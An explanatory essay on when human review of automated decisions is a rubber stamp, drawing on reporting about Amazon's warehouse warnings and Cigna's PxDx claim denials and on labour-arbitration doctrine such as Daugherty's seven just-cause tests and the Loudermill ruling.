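# Human review of consequential AI decisions: what makes it more than a rubber stamp

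## When a human review is only a signature

In a human review of an automated decision, a person (the reviewer) checks what software has decided about someone (the affected person). A decision, such as refusing a loan or issuing a warning for slow work, is automated if software makes it outright or recommends it so strongly that the recommendation usually stands. Laws and company policies often call for human review in the hope that a person will notice what the software missed. Whether the reviewer does notice depends a good deal on what they can see and on what happens to them if they disagree.

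### Where a person comes in

The check can come before the decision takes effect. A bank's software scores a loan application and recommends refusal, and a loan officer has to confirm the refusal before the letter goes out. The check can also come on appeal. A camera reads a number plate, and software issues a parking fine. The driver writes in to say she sold the car in March, and a council employee looks up the sale. Or the check can come afterwards, by sampling. A travel insurer's software pays or refuses small claims within minutes, and once a month a supervisor pulls a hundred closed files to check its decisions.

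Who benefits from a human review depends on when it happens. A review before the decision takes effect covers everyone whose case goes through it, but requires the most staff and causes the most delay. An appeal helps only people who suspect a mistake and have the patience to report it. Checking a sample of past decisions mostly helps future customers, unless the company reopens the old cases in which it finds errors.

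An appeal may also never reach a person. Tiran Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, collected complaints from drivers for Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires people to deliver parcels. The app requires selfies as proof of identity, and one driver received an email ending the account because the pictures "did not meet the requirements". Bajgiran writes that drivers have ten days to appeal and that the appeal goes to a bot. The post relies largely on what drivers said on forums and elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

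Where a person does take part, the default matters. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the phrase "human in the loop", says designers can choose whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits until someone tells it to act. Reviews also differ in depth. In a fresh review (lawyers say *de novo*), the reviewer hears the evidence and decides anew. In a deferential review, the reviewer asks only whether the first decision-maker followed a proper process and reached a reasonable result, and may uphold a decision that he or she would not have made.

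### The test for a rubber stamp

A human review is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have approved the decision whether it was right or wrong.

How often a reviewer agrees with the software doesn't show whether the review was real. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. One reviewer approves all 1,000. Another sends back 15 of the bad ones and approves the other 985. Both agree with the software at least 98.5% of the time, and their signatures look the same on every file they both approved, but only the second reviewer has protected anybody. Speed is only a clue. A reviewer can see at a glance that a photograph shows the wrong car, but could spend an hour on a summary the software wrote without seeing any evidence against it.

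The test also separates a rubber stamp from a bad review. A reviewer who opens the file, thinks about it and reaches the wrong answer could still have reached a different one.

In 2019 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism". *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that his worry was partly legal, because rules written for fully automated decisions stop applying once a human signs. The same blog post quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish on the "moral crumple zone", her term for a human who takes the blame when a highly automated system fails. On that view, a rubber stamp can hurt both the person affected by the decision, who got no real check, and the reviewer who signed. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see the phrase "human in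 the loop" to ask what effect the human has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of it.

### Amazon's warnings

A former worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices. Amazon had dismissed the worker for missing productivity targets, but the worker alleged that the real reason was legally protected activity. In a letter to the board, which CBS News dates to 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracks each worker's rate and automatically issues warnings and dismissals for poor quality or low productivity "without input from supervisors". *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for ‘productivity’* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public.

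According to the passage that the NZ Herald printed, workers received a termination notice after two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within a rolling twelve months. Between August 2017 and September 2018 Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore site for inefficiency, roughly a tenth of the workforce there.

An Amazon spokesperson called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismisses people, and the company told Lecher that supervisors could override the process. KUOW, a Seattle radio station, described how overrides worked for "time off task", Amazon's measure of unexplained gaps in a worker's activity. Managers asked workers each day about absences such as bathroom breaks, and could stop the warning if the answer satisfied them.

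So a person could intervene at the warning stage, after which the termination notice followed from a count. Whether the review was meaningful depended on what managers did on their rounds. A manager who asked about a twenty-minute gap, heard that the scanner had broken and cancelled the warning would pass the test above. If managers rarely asked, or rarely believed the answer, the override existed only on paper. A tally of how many warnings managers stopped, and why, would largely show which was the case.

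Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes individual warnings from personnel files that Amazon had given to government lawyers. A worker in Carteret, New Jersey, received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. in June 2018 for being off task for six minutes earlier in the same shift. Another worker at the same warehouse, who had beaten expectations for weeks, got a notice for reaching only 94% of the productivity goal. The first reprimand came so quickly that a proper inquiry seems unlikely, though a manager could have had a short conversation first. Reuters could not tell whether the notices in the files were typical.

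The labour board never ruled on any of this because the worker withdrew the complaint. The NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), a docket for what appears to be the same case, in Baltimore, shows that the withdrawal was approved on 13 September 2018, nine days after the letter. In 2021 Amazon said it would average time off task over a longer period, which changes what the software measures but not necessarily how carefully anyone checks the result.

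### Cigna's batches

Amazon's process continued unless somebody stopped it, but at the health insurer Cigna a doctor had to sign before the company could refuse a claim on medical grounds. Many US states require a company doctor to review the claim before such a refusal, and regulators expect that doctor to look at the patient's records.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim was for a procedure not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the directors signed the denials in batches without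 seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

According to internal company documents, doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. The directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

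The motive was to save money. Cigna had been paying many small claims because a conventional denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, defended it by saying that it picked out claims the company had a right to refuse and that making doctors examine each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". But a list of codes leaves out what is particular about a patient, so it can be wrong. If it were always right, his argument would have some force, since a doctor's review would add expense without changing any decision.

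Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. This was a strange requirement, since the test was how a deficiency would be found. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. By the former employees' account, the first doctor's signature was a rubber stamp. The second doctor's letter refers to the records, so that may have been a real review that reached a poor conclusion. The third was a fresh review, which van Terheyden got only because he kept appealing. Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

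Cigna disputes much of this. It told the reporters that PxDx exists to speed up payment, that the reviews happen after treatment and so deny nobody care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a 2025 court filing, the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Even by that account, the reviewer could catch a claim that the software had wrongly matched against the policy, but would have had trouble catching a mistyped diagnosis code or a patient whose history justified an exception.

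The filing belongs to a lawsuit that Cigna members brought in California in July 2023 and that is still running. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dismissed the members' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna had shown that their denials had not gone through it. But the judge let the central complaint go forward. The members' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The judge rejected that reading even when assuming the most deferential standard available. He wrote that it would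 let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

A judge at that stage takes the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did. By August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. The plaintiffs proposed to ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of a class of members. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

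### When the reviewer could have known better

If the former employees are right, diligence would not have helped the doctors who signed the PxDx batches, because wrong and right denials looked the same on the screen. Other reviews fail even though the reviewer has the evidence. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who did open her files, which the company's nurses had prepared. In one, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, and a nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said that her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. A nurse made the error in that file, but the reviewer would face the same pressure if software had made it.

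Even without pressure from above, a reviewer can let a mistake through because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a benefits officer might accept the income shown by the software even though the payslip on the desk shows a lower one. The officer may assume that the system has better data, or may never have compared the two figures. Giving reviewers a full file and plenty of time does not by itself prevent this.

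### Why look to labour arbitration

Labor arbitrators were professionally reviewing employers' decisions about workers long before software issued warnings. Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Most union contracts instead require just cause, which means the employer needs a good reason, established fairly, to discipline or dismiss someone. When the union thinks a dismissal doesn't meet that standard, it files a grievance. If the two sides cannot settle it, they take it to an arbitrator, a neutral person they choose together. The arbitrator holds a hearing and issues a binding written decision, called an award, which can uphold the dismissal, reduce it to a lighter penalty or reinstate the worker, often with back pay.

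An arbitrator is in much the same position as a reviewer on appeal. Someone has already decided, there is a file, and the organisation would like the decision to stand. Over the decades arbitrators have worked out what to ask, and the best-known list is the seven tests that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty published in the 1960s. Much of the list concerns how the employer reached its conclusion, such as whether anyone investigated before deciding and whether the worker had a chance to answer. Those questions apply to the cases above with little change. An arbitrator reviewing the Carteret reprimand, for example, would want to know whether anybody had asked the worker about the six minutes.

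The close fit does not make arbitration the right model for reviewing AI decisions. Arbitrators were judging human managers, whom a union's lawyer can call as witnesses and ask what they knew and why they acted. Software cannot testify this way, and the people who run it may be unable to explain a particular score. The volume of decisions is also different, since a hearing takes several people's time for one dismissal, while Cigna's doctors issued 300,000 denials in two months. Arbitrators are also more independent, because the union helps choose them, whereas Cigna's medical directors worked for Cigna. Arbitration may protect workers mainly through the hearing and the neutral arbitrator. If so, a company that borrowed only the arbitrators' questions would get much less out of them.

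## The seven questions arbitrators ask about a dismissal

Most union contracts that require just cause never define it, and few early arbitrators tried to. Harry Platt did, in a 1947 award in a dispute at the Riley Stoker Corporation. He wrote that an arbitrator could perhaps do no better than ask how "reasonable men, mindful of the habits and customs of industrial life", should have acted in the same position, given what the community regards as fair dealing. The arbitrator would then judge by that standard whether the worker's conduct was defensible and whether the penalty was just. In *Arbitral Discretion*, a paper for the National Academy of Arbitrators, Dunsford (1989) thought this might still be as good a definition as any if it were made gender neutral.

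Platt's definition leaves much open. Two arbitrators could agree on every fact about a man asleep on the night shift and still disagree about what a reasonable employer would do. It is also unclear whether an employer who dismissed somebody on a guess, and turned out to be right, had just cause. This second gap matters because, as Dunsford observed, employers and unions seldom disagree about whether a kind of conduct, such as stealing, deserves discipline. They argue about whether this worker did it, how much proof the company needs, what follows if a manager skipped the usual procedure, and whether the penalty was too harsh.

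Carroll Daugherty, a professor of labour economics at Northwestern University, turned those recurring arguments into a checklist. He first used its substance in a railway case in 1958, published it with an award in 1964 and last revised it in 1972. The best-known version is attached to his award in *Enterprise Wire Co* (Daugherty, 1966), on the dismissal of a wire cleaner. He said the list summarised the "common law" that arbitrators had built up case by case, though Dunsford and others dispute that description.

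### The list and its notes

In plain words, the appendix, *Test Applicable For Learning Whether Employer Had Just And Proper Cause* (Daugherty, 1966), asks:

1. Did the company warn the employee that this conduct could lead to discipline?
2. Did the rule or order serve the orderly, efficient and safe running of the business, and ask only what the company could properly expect of the employee?
3. Before imposing the discipline, did the company try to find out whether the employee had in fact broken the rule?
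4. Was that investigation fair and objective?
5. Did the manager who acted as "judge" obtain substantial evidence of guilt?
6. Has the company applied its rules and penalties even-handedly to all employees?
7. Did the penalty fit the seriousness of the offence and the employee's record?

*Investigatory Due Process and Arbitration*, a 1992 paper by Ver Ploeg for the same academy, counts four of the questions as concerning the merits of the case and the other three, numbers 3 to 5, as concerning how the company handled its investigation. Almost any employer can claim to have investigated fairly, so these three would be easy to satisfy on paper without the notes that Daugherty wrote under each question.

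Under the third question, Daugherty gave the employee a "day in court", meaning a right to know the charge with reasonable precision and to answer it. The company must normally investigate before it decides. A later grievance hearing doesn't excuse a failure to do so, because by then there has usually been "too much hardening of positions". The investigation should also look into possible justifications. A worker who broke a rule by leaving his machine may have had a good reason, such as helping someone who had fallen.

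The notes to the next two questions deal with the person who decides. A manager may act as both prosecutor and judge but may not also be a witness against the employee. Daugherty thought it essential that a higher, detached official take the judge's role and perform it conscientiously. If only the worker and a supervisor saw the incident, the official should question the supervisor as rigorously as an outsider would. The official should also "actively search out witnesses and evidence" instead of just taking what people volunteer.

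A plant manager who signs whatever the foreman sends up is a rubber stamp, regardless of his rank. Following these notes gives him several chances to catch a mistake by the foreman, and if the company keeps a record of what he did, it can later show an arbitrator that he used those chances.

### The wire cleaner

The award shows how demanding the questions were in practice. Enterprise Wire hired the man, whom Daugherty calls X, in April 1965 to clean wire rod on the second shift. Coils reached him welded together in sets of three. He cleaned each set in an acid tank and attached a cardboard tag listing its size, other details and the machine it should go to next. A missing tag could delay production or result in a customer getting the wrong wire. The company dismissed him on 8 October, after supervisors found sets with no tag or no machine number on three mornings in a row. He also had a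 record of absences.

The company had a strong case on warning. Daugherty required an employer to have told the employee about the rules and penalties, in speech or in writing, except for offences such as theft or drunkenness that any worker knows to be serious. Enterprise Wire gave every employee a booklet of rules. It had twice suspended X for a day because he missed work without calling in. During the last week three managers spoke to him about the tags, and on the final evening the assistant superintendent told X he would have to discharge him if the next morning's sets were not identified.

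Nobody disputed that the tagging rule was reasonable. If X had thought otherwise, he would still have had to obey it and file a grievance under Daugherty's notes, unless he sincerely believed that obeying would seriously and immediately endanger his safety or integrity. The 1972 version, which Dunsford reprints, treats written company rules as almost always reasonable because someone has usually thought about them. It treats a foreman's spur-of-the-moment orders as less reliable. Daugherty's example was an order to run a high-speed band saw known to be unsafe.

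The investigation was weaker. The company conceded that X might have tagged everything and that someone or some accident might have removed the tags after he went home. It didn't question the material handlers who moved the wire, though it could have, and it couldn't show that it had asked X for an explanation. Daugherty still answered the third and fourth questions with "a moderate 'Yes'" because X had had the chance to explain himself when the managers spoke to him, a relatively detached official had made the decisive inquiries, and missing machine numbers, unlike missing tags, needed no further inquiry. That seems lenient, since Daugherty wanted managers to search out witnesses.

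He called the question about evidence the crucial one. X's foreman had spot-checked the tags each evening and found them entirely satisfactory, but he stopped an hour before the shift ended, and nobody checked again until morning. Company witnesses testified that X had twice admitted tagging only "most" of his sets. X denied saying so and testified that he had tagged them all, and that two lacked machine numbers only because someone had come to take them straight to the right machine.

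Daugherty wrote that he had no means of resolving the conflict. He asked instead whether the plant manager had reasonable grounds to believe his subordinates, and found that he did, since nothing suggested that anyone was trying to frame X. The evidence had to be substantial but did not have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Daugherty upheld the dismissal without deciding what had happened to the tags. In 1972 he added that a manager weighing conflicting stories could consider which side had the stronger reasons to lie.

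The company passed the test of even-handedness because the union had no evidence of discrimination. The note on this point matters mostly to employers who have stopped enforcing a rule. They may start enforcing it again if they first tell all employees that they will. Under the 1972 notes, comparisons must also be between similar offenses. For example, a worker who takes one nip of gin from a colleague's bottle has committed a less serious offense than the colleague who brought it in and kept drinking from it in the locker room.

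The last question involved X's disciplinary record. The union argued that his absences had no bearing on the dismissal because the company had already punished him for them. Daugherty rejected this, but his notes limit how an employer can use past discipline. The record may help set the penalty once the company has properly found the employee guilty, but it may "never be used to discover whether he was guilty" of the new offence. A manager who knows about two suspensions will find a third accusation easy to believe. Software that counts old warnings as evidence of a new offence would make the same error.

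The union also argued that the company owed X three warning notices for the same offence before it could dismiss him. Daugherty replied that this rule came from the company's booklet, not the contract, and that the booklet did not require the notices to be for the same offence. He answered "yes" to all seven questions, though some more strongly than others, and denied the grievance.

### What one "no" does

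A single "no" normally means the employer lacked just cause. Daugherty reasoned that a "no" reveals something arbitrary, capricious, unreasonable or discriminatory in the decision, serious enough to count as an abuse of the employer's discretion. An arbitrator who finds such an abuse may substitute his own judgment for the company's. Because the questions apply to what the company did before the worker filed a grievance, an employer can't make up for a missing investigation with overwhelming proof of guilt at the hearing.

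Daugherty allowed an occasional exception, when the "no" answers are so weak and the others so strong that the arbitrator may reduce the penalty without cancelling it, for example by reinstating a dismissed worker without back pay. He insisted that this was not "spineless" difference-splitting, but he gave no rule for telling a weak "no" from a strong one. In 1972 he warned that nobody could feed the facts of a case into a "computer" and get the right answer out.

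A contract can also narrow the inquiry. Daugherty had seen one under which the arbitrator could decide only whether the employee had committed the act. An arbitrator under that contract might be limited to the question about evidence, or at most to the three questions about the investigation.

Sometimes an employer has to act before it can investigate. If two workers start fighting beside a running press, the supervisor has to get them off the floor. Daugherty said that the employer should then normally suspend them, investigate, and only afterwards make the final decision. Suspension lets the employer deal with the danger at once and keep an open mind about guilt. If the investigation clears a worker, he returns to his job with full pay for the time he lost.

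### The damaged drums

Daugherty first attached his list to the 1964 award in the Grief Bros. Cooperage Corporation case, which Dunsford recounts. A machine operator closed fibre drums by tapping metal tops onto them with a wooden mallet. His record was poor, with several oral warnings and two suspensions. The foreman noticed that unduly hard blows had damaged two of the tops, and he saw the operator damage a drum by kicking it. The foreman fired the operator on the spot and later manhandled him during an altercation in the office.

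Daugherty accepted that the man's record would otherwise have supported dismissal under progressive discipline, the practice of raising the penalty with each offence. But the foreman had acted as witness, prosecutor and judge within a few minutes and fired him without an investigation, so the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 were "no".

An investigation might have added nothing, since the foreman saw the kick himself. But a detached manager might have asked whether the tops fitted badly that day, or whether the two men had quarrelled before. The scuffle in the office makes the second question seem worth asking.

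Daugherty admitted that the "no" answers might seem technical and that the man might have been "guilty as hell". He compared the case to those of gangsters who escape conviction on legal technicalities, which he called unfortunate. But he wrote that the same technicalities "protect the innocent from unjust, unwarranted punishment", and that every accused employee has a right to a hearing before the employer imposes discipline.

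Overturning a deserved dismissal because the employer didn't investigate properly is meant to protect other workers. Before anyone has checked, an innocent person's case can look just like a guilty person's. If arbitrators upheld every dismissal that later proved deserved, employers would have less reason to check at all, and some of the people they dismissed would be innocent. The drawback is that a careless worker gets his job back. Whether that is justified depends on whether employers investigate more carefully after losing such a case, which we can't tell from one award.

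Daugherty reinstated the operator without back pay, which in effect turned the dismissal into a four-month suspension. Dunsford found this incongruous, because Daugherty had just held that an employer may not punish a worker without first inquiring, yet he left the operator with a heavy punishment. The award looks like the compromise that Daugherty described two years later for weak "no" answers, but in the drum case he said that the "no" answers carried "great weight".

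### The employer on trial

In the 1972 version, from an award in a case at the Whirlpool Corporation, Daugherty wrote that it is the employer "who is 'on trial' before the arbitrator". In his view, the company acts as a trial court when it investigates and decides, and the arbitrator acts as an appeals court, asking whether the company gave the worker a fair trial and reached a reasonable verdict. He reasoned that the hearing takes place long after the event and that an arbitrator rarely has the means to try the employee again.

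Dunsford, drawing on an article by Donald McPherson, traces the idea to Daugherty's work on the National Railroad Adjustment Board, which settled disputes between railways and their workers. As a referee there, Daugherty heard no witnesses and never saw the dismissed employee. Representatives of the two sides argued before him about the facts the railway's own investigation had found. He could not seek out witnesses the railway had not looked for. A reviewer who receives an automated decision as a closed file has the same reason to ask how the file was compiled.

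Because Daugherty saw the arbitrator as a kind of appeals court, he was strict about procedure but deferred to the company's judgment. He imagined a company dismissing an employee with a long, spotless record for being drunk on the job once. If the first six answers are a firm "yes", the arbitrator should usually let the dismissal stand, even if he would have chosen a lighter penalty himself. Leniency, Daugherty wrote, is "the prerogative of the employer", and an arbitrator should interfere only on compelling evidence that the company abused its discretion. This deference depends on someone at the company having exercised judgment in the first place.

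The questions can help either side. A union can win because the employer skipped an interview, and an employer that conducted the interview properly can argue that the arbitrator should leave its decision alone.

Other arbitrators besides Daugherty also judged the employer's conduct. Getman (1976), in *What Price Employment?*, compared arbitrators with the US Supreme Court, which in criminal cases monitors what officials do before and just after an arrest. Arbitrators had insisted that employers tell workers what could get them dismissed and hear their side before punishing them. They had also refused to consider admissions that company officials obtained by trickery or coercion. Getman noted that arbitrators seldom asked only whether the employee had done something that justified dismissal. But he thought Daugherty's version was too formal and left too little room for the arbitrator to find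 facts. Most arbitrators hear witnesses and judge the evidence afresh, so many reject the idea that they sit as an appeals court.

### Public employees and *Loudermill*

Daugherty's questions apply to a private employer through its union contract. Government employers in the United States must also obey the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court settled what the clause requires when a government body dismisses someone who, by law, can be dismissed only for cause.

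The Cleveland school board hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979. He had stated on his application that he had never been convicted of a felony. Eleven months later the board found that he had a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him by letter for dishonesty, without giving him a chance to respond. When he appealed to the city's Civil Service Commission, he said he had believed the conviction was for a misdemeanour, a less serious crime. The referee recommended reinstatement, but the commission upheld the dismissal about nine months after he appealed.

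Records established Loudermill's conviction but not whether he had lied about it, and the board decided that question without asking him. The justices found his explanation plausible because he had received only a fine and a suspended six-month sentence.

They heard his case together with Richard Donnelly's. Donnelly was a bus mechanic whom the school board in Parma, Ohio, had fired for failing an eye exam. The exam related to driving school buses, not repairing them, and he had turned down a chance to retake it. After a year of disputes over deadlines, the commission gave him his job back, but without back pay. Education Week (1985) reported that Ohio and 19 other states had civil-service laws that let dismissed public employees argue for their jobs only after the dismissal had taken effect.

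The school boards argued that the legislature which had granted the job protection could also decide what procedure went with it. The Supreme Court rejected this. Ohio had given these employees a property right in their jobs, and the Constitution decided how the state could take it away. Before the dismissal, the employer must give the employee:

- notice of the charges, in speech or in writing;
- an explanation of its evidence;
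- an opportunity to tell his or her side, in person or in writing.

The Court reached this result by weighing the worker's livelihood and the risk of a mistaken dismissal against the government's interest in removing bad employees quickly and cheaply. A short hearing costs little, and an employer gains nothing by mistakenly dismissing a good worker. The justices added that even when nobody disputes the facts, a permissible dismissal may be unnecessary, and the worker's only meaningful chance to persuade the decision-maker is likely to come before the dismissal takes effect.

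The hearing can be modest. The Court called it "an initial check against mistaken decisions", meant to establish whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the charges and whether they support the dismissal. This was enough because Ohio law provided a full hearing afterwards. An employer that sees a significant hazard in keeping the employee at work can suspend him with pay. Under Daugherty's version of suspension, employees would get their lost pay only if the investigation cleared them, which is harder on anyone who needs the wages in the meantime.

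Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the two men should have had a chance to respond, but thought the Court had asked for too little. When witnesses contradict each other, he wanted employees to be able to cross-examine them and call their own before losing their wages. He pointed out that employers have a reason to end a case quickly if they must keep paying until it ends, but lose that reason if only the worker suffers from the delay. Justice William Brennan observed that Loudermill and Donnelly had not disputed the facts behind their dismissals, so the Court had not prescribed a procedure for employees who do. The ruling revived a lawsuit that a lower court had thrown out, but did not give Loudermill his job back.

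The Court requires much less than Daugherty does. A public employer can meet the Court's minimum without a detached judge or a search for witnesses. Ver Ploeg preferred a similar standard for private workplaces. She proposed that arbitrators simply ask whether the worker had a meaningful opportunity to tell his or her side before the employer imposed discipline. She argued that accusations too often rest on false proof that someone has invented or naively believed, and that a conversation can clear this up before anyone has to save face. She conceded that her test might let an employer hear the worker out with no intention of changing its mind.

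## How far arbitrators follow the seven questions, and how cases come out

By the late 1980s, newcomers to American labour arbitration were learning Daugherty's questions as the way to decide a dismissal case. The American Arbitration Association printed them in its workshop manual, and an American Bar Association handbook reproduced one of his awards as a model. Dunsford, a law professor and past president of the National Academy of Arbitrators, told the academy in 1989 that the questions might help to organise a textbook but were "misleading in substance and distracting in application" when used to decide real disputes.

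### Dunsford's objections

Dunsford thought the questions made good sense on the National Railroad Adjustment Board, where Daugherty had developed them. By the time a case reaches the board, a railway official has already held the hearing, decided whom to believe and ruled on guilt, as Mittenthal and Vaughn explain in *Working at the Margins of Just Cause*, a 2006 paper for the academy. But in other private workplaces, most arbitrators hold the hearing themselves. If the foreman never interviewed a witness, the union can call that witness to testify, so the arbitrator has less need to hold the omission against the employer.

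Even on the railways, some people thought Daugherty was too strict. When he first applied the substance of his questions, in 1958, the board's employer members complained that he had set aside a dismissal on a narrow technical point.

Dunsford also denied that the list summarised what arbitrators generally did. He had few objections to the questions about warnings, sensible rules, even-handedness and proportionate penalties. But he said arbitrators "differ radically" on whether discipline must be overturned because the employer did not investigate properly first. The training manuals presented one side of that argument as settled law.

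Dunsford's most serious objection was that a checklist can distract the arbitrator from the real dispute. Suppose the union admits that a worker knew the rule and broke it, and argues only that ten colleagues did the same and kept their jobs. An arbitrator working through the list would deal with warnings and investigations before reaching that argument. Dunsford compared reading a Daugherty opinion to assembling a bicycle from the instruction sheet. He thought that the employer and the union know better than the arbitrator what they disagree about, and that they choose a broad phrase like "just cause" because they cannot foresee every case.

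That argument assumes the worker has a capable advocate. Someone appealing a refused loan usually has no lawyer and may not know what data the software used. A reviewer who considers only the points the applicant raises could easily miss the actual mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. In such a case, a checklist can partly make up for the lack of an advocate.

### Replies, and a theory of just cause

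The academy invited a union lawyer and a management lawyer to respond. Donald Cohen, the union lawyer, largely agreed with Dunsford. He saw the employer as police and prosecutor, and the arbitrator as the first real judge of the case. He would have reduced the seven questions to three: whether the company followed proper procedure, whether the worker did it, and whether the offence was serious enough for the penalty.

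Cohen also quoted another union lawyer, Bruce Miller, who admired Daugherty's questions as a model of due process. Miller warned that an employer starts with "substantial psychological momentum" because the dismissal has already happened and the arbitrator would have to undo it. He wanted arbitrators to counteract this by holding the employer strictly to its burden of proof.

Robert Mignin, giving management's view, thought arbitrators already had too much freedom. He wanted them to ask only whether the employer had a good-faith business reason, and to leave the penalty alone unless it was arbitrary or discriminatory, however unfair it seemed to them. He argued that penalties depend on the business, since a hospital may need to dismiss anyone who steals medication worth pennies, while a factory might start with a warning for someone who steals a nail. Yet Mignin would test whether the employer's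 reason was sound by asking whether the company confronted the worker, what the witnesses said and why it did not believe his account. Those questions are close to Daugherty's, which suggests that even a deferential arbitrator needs to look at how the employer reached its decision.

Abrams and Nolan (1985), in *Toward a Theory of "Just Cause" in Employee Discipline Cases*, complained that arbitrators were reaching inconsistent results that served neither side. They tried to start from principles, asking what an employer and an employee owe each other. In a passage Dunsford quotes, they say an employee is entitled to keep the job if he attends regularly, obeys the work rules, does work of reasonable quality and quantity, and does not interfere with the business. Management may discipline him only to reform him, deter similar conduct or protect the efficient running of the business. The union's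 interest is in fairness, which includes due process, equal treatment and attention to the individual.

A theory like this helps explain what a procedural rule is for. A warning, for instance, gives an employee the chance to reform before he loses his job, so skipping the warning matters more for lateness than for theft. But Abrams and Nolan accepted that nobody would find a simple definition of just cause and arbitrators would still have to use their judgment.

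### Fresh and deferential review

Arbitrators review penalties more freely now than they once did. In 1945 Whitley McCoy wrote that an arbitrator should not change a penalty that management had chosen in good faith, after a fair investigation and in line with similar cases. He reasoned that equally reasonable people differ about how serious an offence is. Mittenthal and Vaughn believe that many arbitrators of the 1940s and 1950s, perhaps most, agreed with him. Later arbitrators, following Platt, came to ask whether the penalty seemed reasonable to them.

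Mittenthal and Vaughn speculate about the reasons for the change. Arbitrators may have come to see themselves as judges, who pass sentence as well as decide guilt. They may also have absorbed the idea that punishment should reform people. And as more of them came to live on arbitration fees, they had reason to favor compromises that left neither side wholly defeated. The disadvantage of the newer approach, the two arbitrators admit, is that the outcome depends heavily on the values of whoever hears the case.

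Fresh review can correct a careless first decision because the reviewer can find what the first decision-maker missed. A deferential reviewer will miss it too, unless they check how the decision-maker gathered the evidence. So rules about process matter most when the reviewer sees only a record that someone else compiled. Even by Cigna's own account, its medical directors were in much the same position as the railway referee, except that their files weren't based on an investigation.

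Reviewers do not always defer when they are supposed to. US courts are supposed to defer heavily to arbitrators, and in 1987 the Supreme Court held that a judge should not reject an award merely because the arbitrator misread the contract. The following year a federal appeals court ruled on two cases at the S.D. Warren Company, which had dismissed workers for breaking a rule about drugs on its property. The arbitrators had reduced the dismissals to suspensions because they thought the contract left the penalty open. The appeals court thought the contract plainly allowed dismissal, and held that the arbitrators had exceeded their authority. Dunsford thought the judges were replacing the arbitrators' reading with their own.

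### When the employer's procedure was faulty

Arbitrators might disagree about a dismissal when the employer proves that a worker started a fight but the union proves that the company's investigator was biased against employees. In this example from *The conventional wisdom of discharge arbitration outcomes and remedies* (Bognanno, Booth and colleagues, 2014), some arbitrators would cancel the dismissal because the investigation was unfair, while others would uphold it because the worker did start the fight.

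Dunsford reported that many reputable arbitrators ask instead how much the fault harmed the worker. Lawyers call this the harmful error standard, and the academy has debated it alongside Daugherty's questions in *To what extent do and should the seven tests guide arbitrators*. *A study of reversal determinants in discipline and discharge arbitration awards* (1996) fits his description, because it lists procedural error that prejudices the employee's rights among the five main reasons arbitrators overturn discipline. The others are weak evidence, mitigating circumstances, unequal or arbitrary treatment, and misapplied rules.

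Robert Schwartz, a lawyer for unions, told their members much the same in Labor Notes' *Time to Update the Union Handbook on 'Just Cause'* (2013). He criticised Daugherty for leaving out progressive discipline and saying too little about mitigating circumstances, and warned that the list encouraged unions to arbitrate hopeless cases. He wrote that no published award seemed to have reinstated a worker only because the investigation was insufficient, though Daugherty's own award about the damaged drums appears to have done so. Schwartz's replacement list still requires an employer to interview the worker, or hold a hearing, before imposing discipline.

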